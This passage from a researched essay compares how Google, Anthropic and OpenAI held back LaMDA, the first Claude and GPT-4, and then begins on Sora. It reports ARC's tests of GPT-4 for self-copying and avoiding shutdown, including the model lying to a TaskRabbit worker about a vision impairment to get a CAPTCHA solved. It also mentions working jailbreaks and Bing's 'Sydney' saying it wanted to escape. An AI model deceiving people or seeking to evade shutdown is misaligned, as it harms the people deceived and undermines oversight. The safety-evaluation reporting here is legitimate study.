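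Google's leaders gave a second reason in December 2022, when an employee asked at a staff meeting whether LaMDA had been a missed opportunity. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, answered that the company faced more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and had to move more conservatively, according to a CNBC report quoted by Slashdot. According to the same report, as reposted by Newsio (2022), Pichai and Dean also said that Google had capabilities similar to ChatGPT's, but that mistakes would harm it more because people have to trust the answers they get from Google. This concern is partly for users and partly for the company.

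Current and former employees told the Journal that executives feared a bad demonstration could damage the search advertising business. In 2022 that business brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue at Google's parent company, Alphabet. A good chatbot could have hurt the business too. Android Authority, summarising a *New York Times* report, noted that Google's own chatbot might cannibalise its advertising, presumably because people who get a full answer have less reason to click on anything. Google executives do not appear to have offered this as a reason for holding LaMDA back.

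Earlier scandals probably made all these worries worse. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into posting messages in support of Hitler, and some Google employees feared a repeat. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, said the company had fired her after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. Releasing such a model soon afterwards would have revived the dispute.

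Google also held back models other than chatbots. In 2022 it announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters according to *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024), nearly four times as many as LaMDA. It also announced an image generator, Imagen, that year, and put neither model on general release when it announced them. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), Imagen's developers reported that human raters preferred its pictures to those of OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and several other systems. An image generator does not answer search queries, so a wish to protect search from a substitute cannot explain why Google held Imagen back. Concern about offensive or misleading output could explain the decision for all three models, and so could concern about Google's reputation. Withholding Imagen didn't keep image generators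 from the public, because Stability AI published Stable Diffusion within months.

### Two departures, then ChatGPT

De Freitas and Shazeer were losing patience well before ChatGPT. According to the Journal, Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, without promising to release it. They left in late 2021 and in November incorporated Character Technologies, better known as Character.AI. Shazeer later said in an interview that they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup". In 2022 Character.AI released software that lets people talk to chatbots playing characters such as Socrates.

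Google lost expertise by delaying the release of its chatbots. Researchers often want people to use what they build, and when a company refuses to release it, they can take their knowledge to a competitor. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, left Google for this reason, though a later deal with Character.AI, the startup he co-founded, brought him back.

ChatGPT passed a million users in early December 2022, and before Christmas the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had issued a "code red" in response. Business Insider's *Google's management has reportedly issued a 'code red'* (2022) relayed that Pichai had moved some teams onto AI products. He also brought Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, into several meetings on the subject, according to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*.

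Some executives still argued for caution in public. At a conference that month, James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, spoke of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*).

On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA's technology. Google said it was already testing Bard inside and outside the company and aimed to release it widely in the coming weeks. The next day Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology.

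Bard's first public demonstration contained a factual error. Business Insider's *Two Google engineers built a ChatGPT-like AI chatbot years ago* (2023) reports that employees called the announcement "rushed" and "botched". John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, agreed that the chatbot was not "really ready for a product yet". Pichai asked every employee to spend two to four hours testing it. Staff were still pressing him about the strategy at a company meeting on 2 March (Mollman, 2023). Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards.

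To explain the change, Google said that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing a product, and that with so much excitement about chatbots, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. The company also said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, which may partly explain the release. But people who had used tools built on LaMDA told the Journal that the tools sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. Google seems to have released Bard more because it lowered its standard than because LaMDA had improved. Its principles were probably not the only reason it had held LaMDA back, since they gave it no reason to release the model after a rival's success.

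### How much the caution cost

The dates make Google's decision to hold back its chatbots easy to criticize. It published the Meena paper almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, and the LaMDA paper ten months before. The Journal described the researchers' chatbot as more powerful than any other available when they began pushing for its release. By early 2023 both men had left, and Google was rushing out a product that its chairman had doubts about.

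The delay looks worse when measured the same way as the earlier cases. Nearly 21 months passed between Pichai's presentation of LaMDA and the announcement of Bard. The delay since the end of training could be longer or shorter, depending on which version of LaMDA is counted, because the model kept changing. If ChatGPT counts as a match for LaMDA, the lag between Google's release and a rival's match was negative, because customers could use ChatGPT more than two months before Google announced Bard.

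Nobody appears to have published a test of the 2022 LaMDA against the original ChatGPT. Pichai and Dean said Google had similar capabilities, but they were answering employees who thought the company had fallen behind. Google's tests measured whether LaMDA's conversation was sensible, safe and accurate, not whether people would find it as useful as ChatGPT for writing an essay or fixing a program. In one of the LaMDA paper's examples, the model wrote incomplete code when a user asked it to reverse a piece of text in another programming language.

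Google's defenders can also point to the problems that followed when companies did release chatbots. Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations with Bing in February 2023, after users reported inaccurate and sometimes unhinged replies. Google's own staff treated a single error by Bard as a serious embarrassment, which supported Dean's warning about reputation. Pichai reminded employees that some of Google's most successful products had not been first to market.

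Google had good reason to keep LaMDA out of search in 2021, but much weaker reasons to refuse access to almost everybody. A search engine needs accurate answers, and LaMDA, which could not support a quarter of its factual replies, was plainly unfit to replace one. Mistakes would have mattered less in Google Assistant. 9to5Google's *Google has looked at integrating LaMDA into Assistant since 2020* argued that people expect less accuracy from short spoken exchanges than from search, and that Google could have learned from real use. Outside researchers needed even less accuracy, because they would have known they were testing an unfinished model. They might also have found the rare faults that Google's crowd workers missed.

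The secrecy was also too partial to protect Google's technical lead. Google had published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built on it. The Meena and LaMDA papers then described the models' size, training data and methods in detail, so competitors could read how Google had built them, while Google did not learn how millions of people would use them. Withholding the chatbots but publishing the papers is roughly what a company would do if it mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment, since a company protecting its lead would have withheld the papers too.

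Google lost the chance to be first with a popular chatbot, but it did not fall behind permanently. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reported on 2 December 2025 that OpenAI's chief executive had declared a "code red" over Google's newer models, as Pichai had over ChatGPT three years earlier. Google could recover from the delay because it had its own chips, a large research staff and income from search. A start-up that held back its only product for as long might not have survived to catch up.

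## The first Claude: a chatbot Anthropic did not release in 2022

Like Google, Anthropic had an unreleased chatbot when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The chatbot was called Claude, and Anthropic was a start-up of about 50 people. Former OpenAI employees had founded it in 2021, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had led the OpenAI teams that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. Amodei says he worried about how other companies would react if Claude came out, whereas Google had worried mostly about what a chatbot's mistakes would do to its users and its reputation.

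### When training ended

In *Core views on AI safety*, an essay on its strategy dated 8 March 2023, Anthropic said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research ahead of any public deployment. By March 2023 it had started to release Claude, because the gap between Claude and the best model available to the public had narrowed. In the same paragraph, Anthropic said it generally did not publish research that makes models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress.

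Perrigo gives a later date in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME magazine, writing that the company had just finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, some three months before ChatGPT's release. That would be around the end of August. Both dates may be right, if Anthropic pre-trained the model in spring and completed post-training in summer. Anthropic had its chatbot for three months before the public had ChatGPT if we count from August, or six to nine months if we count from spring.

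The essay explains why a company would train a powerful model and then not sell it. Anthropic believed that some of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods worked only on large models. One such method was Constitutional AI, in which the developer writes a list of principles and uses a second model to judge how well the first one follows them. Researchers who used only small, old models would therefore miss much of what they needed to study. But the essay also says that safety research must not accelerate the deployment of dangerous technology. Keeping Claude inside the company seemed to let Anthropic study a large model without speeding up deployment elsewhere, at least as long as rivals did not find out about it.

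### From partners to the public

| Date | Who could use Claude |
|---|---|
| Spring or summer 2022 | Anthropic's staff |
| Late 2022 | Selected outsiders in a closed test |
| Early 2023 | Partner companies, and some of their customers |
| 14 March 2023 | Organisations that requested access |
| 11 July 2023 | The general public, with a newer model, Claude 2 |

TechCrunch's *Anthropic launches Claude, a chatbot to rival OpenAI’s ChatGPT* dates the closed test only to late 2022, so it may have begun before or after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude* (2023), Anthropic said it had spent the past few months testing with partners such as Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Another partner, the question-and-answer site Quora, was already offering Claude through its chat app, Poe, so some members of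 the public could talk to Claude before its formal launch.

People usually date Claude's release to the March launch, but access was restricted, since organisations had to apply. The launch also went largely unnoticed because OpenAI presented GPT-4 at the same time, which The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI* called unfortunate timing. Anthropic had published its remark about the shrinking gap six days earlier, so it was comparing Claude with what the public could use before GPT-4.

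The delay before the March launch was roughly ten months to a year counting from spring 2022, or about six and a half months counting from late August. Both figures assume that Anthropic launched the same model it had held back. It had probably improved Claude in the meantime, and Roose (2023), in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, says the company never publicly released the 2022 version.

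### Reasons recalled afterwards

Amodei told Perrigo that he held Claude back to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do", he said, but added that it was "not totally clear-cut". He told the podcast host Nikhil Kamath, in an interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *People by WTF w/ Dario Amodei* (2026), that Anthropic had feared a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build the systems safely. He described a "one-time overhang" in which Anthropic and a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models had become, while almost nobody else could. He said the first company to release a model would reveal that power to everybody, and no later caution could undo that.

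Roose, who spent several weeks at Anthropic in 2023 for the *New York Times*, gives another reason for withholding Claude, which is that employees feared how people might misuse it. Staff could easily have had both worries, but the two lead to different decisions once a rival has launched. Withholding a model can't prevent a race that someone else has already started. It can still prevent some misuse, although less when criminals can turn to a similar model. Anthropic widened access within four months of ChatGPT's launch, which fits the fear of a race better than the fear of misuse.

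All these accounts date from after ChatGPT's success, when having held back a chatbot made Anthropic look good. In the 2026 interview, Amodei brought up the decision after Kamath told him that people distrust anyone who claims to be doing good, and he asked to be judged by his company's actions. The 2023 essay supports his account of the main facts. But Anthropic does not appear to have published anything from 2022 that explains its reasons, so outsiders have to rely on what its leaders remember.

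Anthropic may also have held Claude back because it lacked the infrastructure to serve many users. When Claude launched in March 2023, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company had been investing for several months in the infrastructure to serve its models and was confident of meeting demand. This suggests that Anthropic, with 50 people, could not have handled an audience the size of ChatGPT's in the summer of 2022. It could still have released a small public demonstration, which might have been enough to start the race Amodei feared.

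### What it cost Anthropic

Amodei says the decision was "very commercially expensive" and probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. Perrigo puts the likely loss in the billions of dollars. Nobody can check either claim, because both depend on how the public would have responded to Claude. ChatGPT's success makes it plausible that the first good chatbot would have done very well whoever made it. But OpenAI was bigger and had Microsoft's backing, so it might have quickly overtaken Anthropic even if it had launched second.

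Anthropic also benefited from the decision. According to Perrigo, many people concerned with AI safety took it as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money and acclaim, and they gave Amodei's warnings more weight than those of other executives. Roose thought that Anthropic's preoccupation with safety had improved its image and its standing with regulators and lawmakers. Such a reputation helps a company recruit researchers and raise money, but it hardly makes up for losing the consumer market, and there is no sign that Anthropic held the chatbot back to gain it.

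### A release rule that depends on rivals

The decision implies a rule of holding a model back while it is more capable than anything the public can use, and releasing it once others have caught up. But in 2023 Anthropic said only that the gap had narrowed, which suggests that the company still thought Claude was somewhat ahead. Outsiders could not confirm this because Anthropic did not publish a comparison of the 2022 model with ChatGPT. When Roose tried Claude in mid-2023, he found that it worked roughly as well as ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

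The argument for the rule is that a company following it never moves the public frontier forward itself. Amodei compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two people would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason to betray the other. If two AI companies both wait, they have more time for safety work, but if only one waits, the other takes the market. Each is therefore tempted to launch, regardless of what it expects the other to do. Anthropic waited without any promise from OpenAI or Google to do the same.

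One company's restraint may make little difference when several others can launch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four companies each have an 80 per cent chance of holding back for a year and decide independently. The chance that all four hold back is about 41 per cent. If one of them is certain to hold back, the chance rises to about 51 per cent. That is a real improvement, but the public is still about as likely as not to get a chatbot within the year. Real companies watch each other, so restraint could do more good than this if rivals copied it, or less if they saw a chance to launch first.

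The rule also lets the first company to release a model decide when others can follow. Once OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, Anthropic was free to release Claude even if its safety work was unfinished. Anthropic kept testing for months, but the rule did not require it to. The rule could also make a company withhold a safe and useful model indefinitely because nobody else had built one. If every company followed it strictly, none could go first, and the public would never get a better model. Some people worried about AI would welcome that, but it would be an odd thing for a company that planned to sell its models to support.

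Anthropic's wording allowed a small lead, which avoids the deadlock but makes the rule vague. Companies could move the frontier a long way by taking turns releasing slightly better models, much as OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 made each new step look minor. A company would also have to judge for itself how far ahead its unreleased model was, and it would have an interest in concluding that the lead was small.

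### Whether the delay slowed anything down

Critics of the decision point out that the race began within months anyway. Some evidence suggests that Claude helped start it. According to four people familiar with the matter, cited in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later.

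The account relies on anonymous sources. Two weeks is far too short to build such a system from nothing, so OpenAI must already have had most of what it needed. If the account is right, news of Claude probably affected the timing of ChatGPT's release more than the decision to release it. The account still points to a weakness in Anthropic's plan, because rivals who can't use a withheld model may hurry just as much as if it had been released, provided they know it exists and expect it to come out soon.

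Anthropic's defenders answer that it avoided setting off the race, as it had intended. OpenAI chose to launch ChatGPT, and a rumour about a competitor did not force it to. They also argue that a chatbot known only to a few insiders creates far less excitement than one the public can use. These are good reasons not to blame Anthropic for the launch, but they don't show that its restraint achieved much.

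Amodei makes a stronger claim, that "the world probably gained a few months". If Anthropic finished training at the end of August, holding Claude back gained at most the three months until ChatGPT's release, minus the time Anthropic would have needed to prepare a launch. The spring date allows for a larger gain. If OpenAI did rush because of Claude, the gain was smaller. A few weeks to a few months seems a reasonable guess, assuming an earlier Claude would have caused the same frenzy as ChatGPT.

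The value of those months is also debatable. Anthropic could use them for safety research, but governments and the public did not know there was anything to prepare for. Perrigo observes that ChatGPT alerted regulators to a danger Amodei had worried about for years. In July 2023, Amodei testified about it to the US Senate.

Others thought the important decision was Anthropic's earlier choice to build such models at all. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Roose that a developer who truly believed language models carried existential risk should stop building more advanced ones. Amodei replied that safety researchers need powerful models to study, and that if careful people refused to build AI, only careless people would. He also said that if Anthropic never shipped anything, the models people used would not be the safe ones. That last argument would also have favoured releasing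 Claude in 2022, unless a safer product is worth releasing only once a market for it exists, as Amodei apparently thought.

### Did Anthropic ever promise to follow the rule?

Some people came to believe that Anthropic had adopted the rule permanently. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The post adds that this was Anthropic's general attitude around 2022 but "not a hard public commitment".

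The question became pressing in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised that its largest version beat competitors on most common tests. A reader commenting on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a post defending the release, accused the company of misleading its investor. The evidence for a broken promise is weak because it rests on a second-hand impression of private conversations. Amodei's later phrase "one-time overhang" also suggests that he saw 2022 as a special case. But Anthropic had benefited from its reputation for restraint, and it could have said plainly whether its old approach still applied.

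*Anthropic AI made the right call* argued that matching or beating the leader can slow a race. If OpenAI alone had the best model, investors could expect it to charge high prices in a huge market. If several companies had equally good models, investors would not know which to back and would expect lower profits, so they would put less money into AI. By mid-2024, however, Anthropic alone had raised more than $7 billion, so competition had not driven investors away.

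By the time of Claude 3, Anthropic had a different written test for releasing models. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it pledged not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safety measures. This test applied regardless of what rivals had launched, so Anthropic could release a safe model even if it was the best in the world, but not a dangerous one just because a rival had gone first. Anthropic had long since stopped waiting for others to go first when it held back a model again in 2026, restricting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

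## GPT-4: seven months between training and release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while Anthropic was keeping its first Claude inside the company. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with an older model, GPT-3.5. It released GPT-4 to paying customers on 14 March 2023. OpenAI presented the months between training and release as time spent on safety, but it would have needed to do much of the same work to sell the model at all. This makes it harder to tell how far OpenAI was holding GPT-4 back than it is with GPT-2 or Claude.

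| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 and starts recruiting outside testers |
| November 2022 | Microsoft tests a Bing chatbot in India, reportedly with an early GPT-4 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft presents the new Bing, which uses an unreleased GPT-4 |
| 10 March 2023 | OpenAI's staff try to break the launch version |
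| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |

### Six months or eight

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says that training ended in August but doesn't give the day. The interval before release was almost seven and a half months if training ended on 1 August and about six and a half if it ended on the 31st. OpenAI also says it had been working on the model and its launch plan since early August, which suggests the longer figure is closer. By "training" OpenAI evidently meant pre-training, because the same document describes months of further training afterwards.

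OpenAI has given different lengths for its safety work in this period. On launch day, OpenAI's product page (2023) said it had spent six months making GPT-4 "safer and more aligned". The system card originally said eight months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration, a wording preserved in *GPT 4*, a reference page on the site LifeArchitect. A later edition changed eight to six and added a footnote saying that some safety work, such as tests on checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), had started earlier. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), published three weeks after the launch, said "more than 6 months".

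All of these can be true. Eight months before the launch was mid-July, so the original eight-month figure is correct if OpenAI included the tests on checkpoints, or if it counted every calendar month from August to March. The six-month figure covers most of the time after pre-training. Both figures describe how long OpenAI worked on the model, not how long it held back a finished GPT-4.

### What the outside testers found

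OpenAI eventually brought in more than 50 experts in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and health care. They found the raw pre-trained model hard to use, so OpenAI gave them a version it calls GPT-4-early, which it had trained to follow instructions but given very few safety measures. They also tried later versions as OpenAI added protections. OpenAI acknowledged that most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably influenced which risks they looked for.

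Testers assessing the risks of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines. It shortened their research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. But many answers were too vague to use, and the longer ones were more likely to contain mistakes. Cybersecurity experts found GPT-4 could explain some weaknesses in short programs but was poor at writing code to exploit them. Another tester connected the model to tools for searching chemistry papers and placing orders, and used it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI noted that the same method could find substitutes for dangerous compounds.

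The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers, gather money and other resources, and avoid being shut down. ARC found it ineffective at this. In one task, the model got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment.

ARC never had access to the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the released model, and train it further for the task, before anyone could judge the risk reliably. OpenAI launched GPT-4 without waiting for those tests. The risk was probably small, given how badly the earlier versions had done, but launching without those tests weakens the idea that OpenAI held the model until it had answered the important safety questions.

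### Training GPT-4 to refuse

OpenAI used what the testers found to retrain the model. People wrote sample answers for GPT-4 to imitate, then ranked several of its answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained GPT-4 to give answers that the second model scored higher. OpenAI could teach GPT-4 to refuse certain requests by instructing these people to favour refusals.

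This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, made the model safer but also led it to refuse some harmless requests. OpenAI corrected this with a copy of GPT-4 that followed written rules to classify each answer, for example as a proper refusal, an evasive one, a harmful answer or an acceptable one. Training then rewarded GPT-4 for refusing requests that OpenAI knew to be harmful and answering those it knew to be safe. OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into very similar but harmless ones, to teach GPT-4 more exactly where the limit was.

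OpenAI used a similar approach to reduce invented facts. GPT-4 answered a request, listed the errors in its answer, rewrote the answer without them and checked again, up to five times. OpenAI added pairs of original and corrected answers to the training data, along with answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as false. GPT-4 also helped label examples for the programs that detect misuse. OpenAI was therefore using GPT-4 for useful work well before any customer could, though most of the work it has described was on GPT-4 itself.

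The monitoring programs looked for requests and answers that broke OpenAI's rules, and human reviewers checked their decisions. OpenAI could warn, suspend or ban users who kept breaking the rules. It could not do this to people who had downloaded GPT-2.

### The figures against GPT-3.5

OpenAI said GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content and 40 per cent more likely to give factual answers. Both figures come from OpenAI's internal evaluations.

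The percentages are also relative. If a model is right half the time and becomes 40 per cent more likely to be right, it is still wrong in three answers out of ten. The system card reports that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding false statements about the world. On a published set of prompts that tend to draw offensive replies, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73 per cent of the time, against 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5.

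Both advertised figures compare GPT-4 with a different model, so neither measures what OpenAI achieved between August and March. In *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, Kahn (2023) reports that Jakub Pachocki, a researcher at OpenAI, said GPT-4's larger size and additional pre-training data seemed to account for part of its greater accuracy. Both advantages were already in place when pre-training ended. A better measure is GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a public test whose questions are designed to elicit common falsehoods. According to the system card, the work on invented facts raised accuracy from about 30 per cent for an earlier version to about 60 per cent.

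The card also shows answers from GPT-4-early next to answers from the launch version. The early version listed hypothetical methods when a tester asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, and it pointed to websites when asked where to find unlicensed guns. The launch version refused both requests.

Some of the examples are less flattering. In one, a tester asked the model to reword an antisemitic statement so that Twitter would not remove it, and the launch version still did. In another, the question was who was getting married. The early version suggested sentences that could answer it, while the launch version's response was that it could not give out information about private individuals. OpenAI disclosed that it chose all the examples by hand. It also published "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safety training) that still worked on the launch version.

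### Bing in February 2023

Some members of the public used GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, presented a new Bing with a chatbot that ran on an early version of GPT-4. Few users are likely to have known this. Mollman (2023), writing less than two weeks later, described the new Bing as powered by ChatGPT.

The chatbot soon became notorious, while the new Bing was still open only to a limited group of users. In a long conversation with the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, it called itself Sydney, said it wanted to escape the search engine and declared its love for him. It also insisted that he was not happily married, as Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft and OpenAI rushed to reassure the public, and Microsoft limited conversations to five turns.

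The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot on the unreleased model, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* adds that OpenAI specifically mentioned "inaccurate or bizarre" replies. Microsoft thought it had to test the chatbot with the public. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said in February 2023 that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab", as quoted in NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

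But Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft had already tested the chatbot with the public in India in November 2022, and that users had complained of similar behaviour. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing the test at first, or what it had learned from it. If the people in charge of the launch knew about the complaints, they went ahead anyway. Testing with real users may well find faults that laboratory tests miss, but it protects later users only if the company fixes those faults before a wider release.

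The Indian test may also have broken the two companies' own rules. Microsoft says the companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before release, and that the board's process covered GPT-4. In April 2026 the *New Yorker* reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says the investigation drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Microsoft reportedly denied the story at first and later confirmed it. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, also treats the episode as confirmed but relies on the same investigation. The board may have reviewed GPT-4 properly after people in India had already used it.

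### Was a releasable model waiting?

OpenAI could not sensibly have released GPT-4 in August, when it had only a pre-trained model that even expert testers struggled to use. Ryan Lowe, who helped lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as people intend, told Kahn that the company spent about six months after pre-training making GPT-4 safer and easier to use. A company with no interest in safety would still have wanted to make the model easier to use, and the same human feedback served both purposes.

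The version that OpenAI released could not have existed in 2022, because OpenAI trained it partly on feedback from users of ChatGPT, which launched only at the end of November that year. OpenAI was still testing the launch version four days before release. It had tried several similar versions before then, so the model may have been close to ready for some weeks, but there is no sign that OpenAI finished it in the autumn and then held it back.

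On the other hand, a cruder version of the model, GPT-4-early, could follow instructions, and a less careful company might have sold it with a few filters. Microsoft gave users in India a version of GPT-4 about four months before OpenAI's release and launched one more widely five weeks before the release. OpenAI wrote in April 2023 that it had "waited" more than six months to deploy GPT-4 to better understand its capabilities, benefits and risks.

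Microsoft had put GPT-4 into Bing by February, but the chatbot was not very good, so its behaviour is evidence for both sides. It is weaker evidence about what OpenAI could have released, because Microsoft built its own chatbot and may have trained the model differently. OpenAI had also just gained two months of experience with ChatGPT, so its version might have been less erratic.

OpenAI probably could have released a worse and less safe GPT-4 a few months earlier, around the turn of the year. Most of the seven months therefore looks like time needed to make a good product, and a smaller part like time OpenAI chose to spend on caution. No public record shows how the time was divided. The Decoder later reported that OpenAI squeezed safety testing for GPT-4o, a successor model, into a single week, which gives some idea of how short testing could be when a company is in a hurry.

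How OpenAI spent the seven months matters less for measuring its lead. A rival that finished pre-training an equally strong model on 14 March 2023 would have been about seven months behind and would still have had to do its own post-training.

### The forecasters and another six months

According to the system card, OpenAI spent six months on safety before launching GPT-4 partly because it worried that releasing such a model could make other developers race, lower their safety standards and build dangerous systems sooner. OpenAI called this "acceleration risk". Amodei gave much the same reason for holding back Claude.

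OpenAI recruited forecasters, chosen for their record in forecasting competitions, and asked them how changes to the launch, such as its timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold the model, would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that delaying GPT-4 by a further six months and publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration.

OpenAI did not wait another six months, which would have moved the launch to September 2023. It said recent launches, presumably including ChatGPT's, had shown that quiet publicity achieves little when people can easily try a new ability for themselves. It did not explain why it rejected the longer delay, and that decision is hard to reconcile with the fears it had stated.

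The forecast does not by itself show that OpenAI should have waited longer. The forecasters predicted that a delay would have an effect, but the card does not say whether they recommended one, how large they expected the effect to be, or how confident they were. If waiting six more months would have slowed competitors by only a week, OpenAI could reasonably have decided against it. OpenAI also called its methods for forecasting acceleration experimental.

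By March, delaying GPT-4 would also have withheld less than the forecasters may have assumed. Microsoft was already offering the model through Bing, Google had announced Bard, and Anthropic was about to launch Claude. OpenAI could still have kept GPT-4 from software companies and most of the public, but rivals could already see roughly what such a model could do. ChatGPT's success would have changed the question considerably, and the card doesn't say whether the forecasters made their predictions before or after it.

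OpenAI separately studied how GPT-4 might affect relations between countries, and concluded that the most likely effect was greater demand for competing products abroad. A release can therefore strengthen rivals even if they never copy the model, because customers and governments that have seen it will pay for a local version. Delaying the release only postpones that demand.

### Why March

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn that the company had judged its safety measures good enough. GPT-4 invented fewer facts than its predecessor and was harder to jailbreak, OpenAI's terms banned certain malicious uses, and the company could now monitor for violations. "The model is flawed, ok, but how flawed?" he said. In the system card, OpenAI said the launch balanced limiting risk, allowing good uses and learning from real use. OpenAI made this judgment itself, although it had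 the most to gain from a release, and it did not name a score that GPT-4 had to reach before launch.

OpenAI did have a general argument for not waiting much longer. In *Our approach to AI safety*, it wrote that a company can learn only so much in a laboratory, because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. It also wrote that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI, and that people contribute more effectively to the debate once they have used it. This reasonable argument is almost the reverse of OpenAI's position in 2019, when it held GPT-2 back partly to give people time to discuss the consequences. The argument also suited OpenAI's business, because delaying the release delayed user feedback on the new model. Lowe acknowledged that feedback from ChatGPT users had improved GPT-4, and Kahn noted that this could give OpenAI an advantage that rivals would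 find hard to match.

Customers were also waiting. People who followed AI had known for at least a year that OpenAI was working on GPT-4, and ChatGPT had raised expectations so high that Sam Altman tried to lower them in January, saying that people were "begging to be disappointed". None of this proves that commercial pressure set the release date, but OpenAI's safety case would have been at least as strong in April or May, and the company has not explained why it chose March.

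Even at launch, OpenAI offered GPT-4's image input only through Be My Eyes, an app for people with impaired vision. Anyone willing to pay could use the model, but OpenAI kept secret how it had built it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, computing power, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told Kahn that competition was the main reason, and that safety would become a stronger reason for secrecy as models grew more capable. In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI had described how it built GPT-2 in enough detail for two students to copy it while the full model was still unavailable.

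## Sora: ten months from demonstration to product

OpenAI announced Sora, a model that makes video from a written description, on 15 February 2024, when hardly anyone outside the company could use it. It put a version on sale on 9 December, a little under ten months later. By contrast, OpenAI had released GPT-4 the day it presented it. Less than two weeks after Sora's launch, OpenAI withheld another model in the same way, announcing its reasoning model o3 before releasing it.

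Sora starts with a clip of visual noise and removes the noise over many steps until a scene appears. It works on many frames at a time, which helps it keep a person or object looking the same after they pass out of view. OpenAI's announcement, *Sora*, included unedited sample clips from the model. OpenAI said Sora could make videos up to a minute long but admitted that it got some physics wrong. For example, someone might bite a cookie and leave no bite mark.

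The announcement gave no release date. Tim Brooks, who helped lead the project, said OpenAI had no timeline for a product and was still collecting feedback, The Decoder reported. In March, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that Sora would come out "definitely this year" and perhaps within a few months, according to 9to5Google (2024).

| Date | Who could use Sora |
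|---|---|
| 15 February 2024 | OpenAI's staff, red teamers, and selected artists, designers and film-makers |
| September 2024 | The same groups, with red teamers now testing the planned product |
| 26 November 2024 | Anyone, for about three hours, after a leak |
| 9 December 2024 | Adults who paid for ChatGPT, except in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area |
| 26 April 2026 | Nobody, through the website or app |

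### The model on sale was a new one

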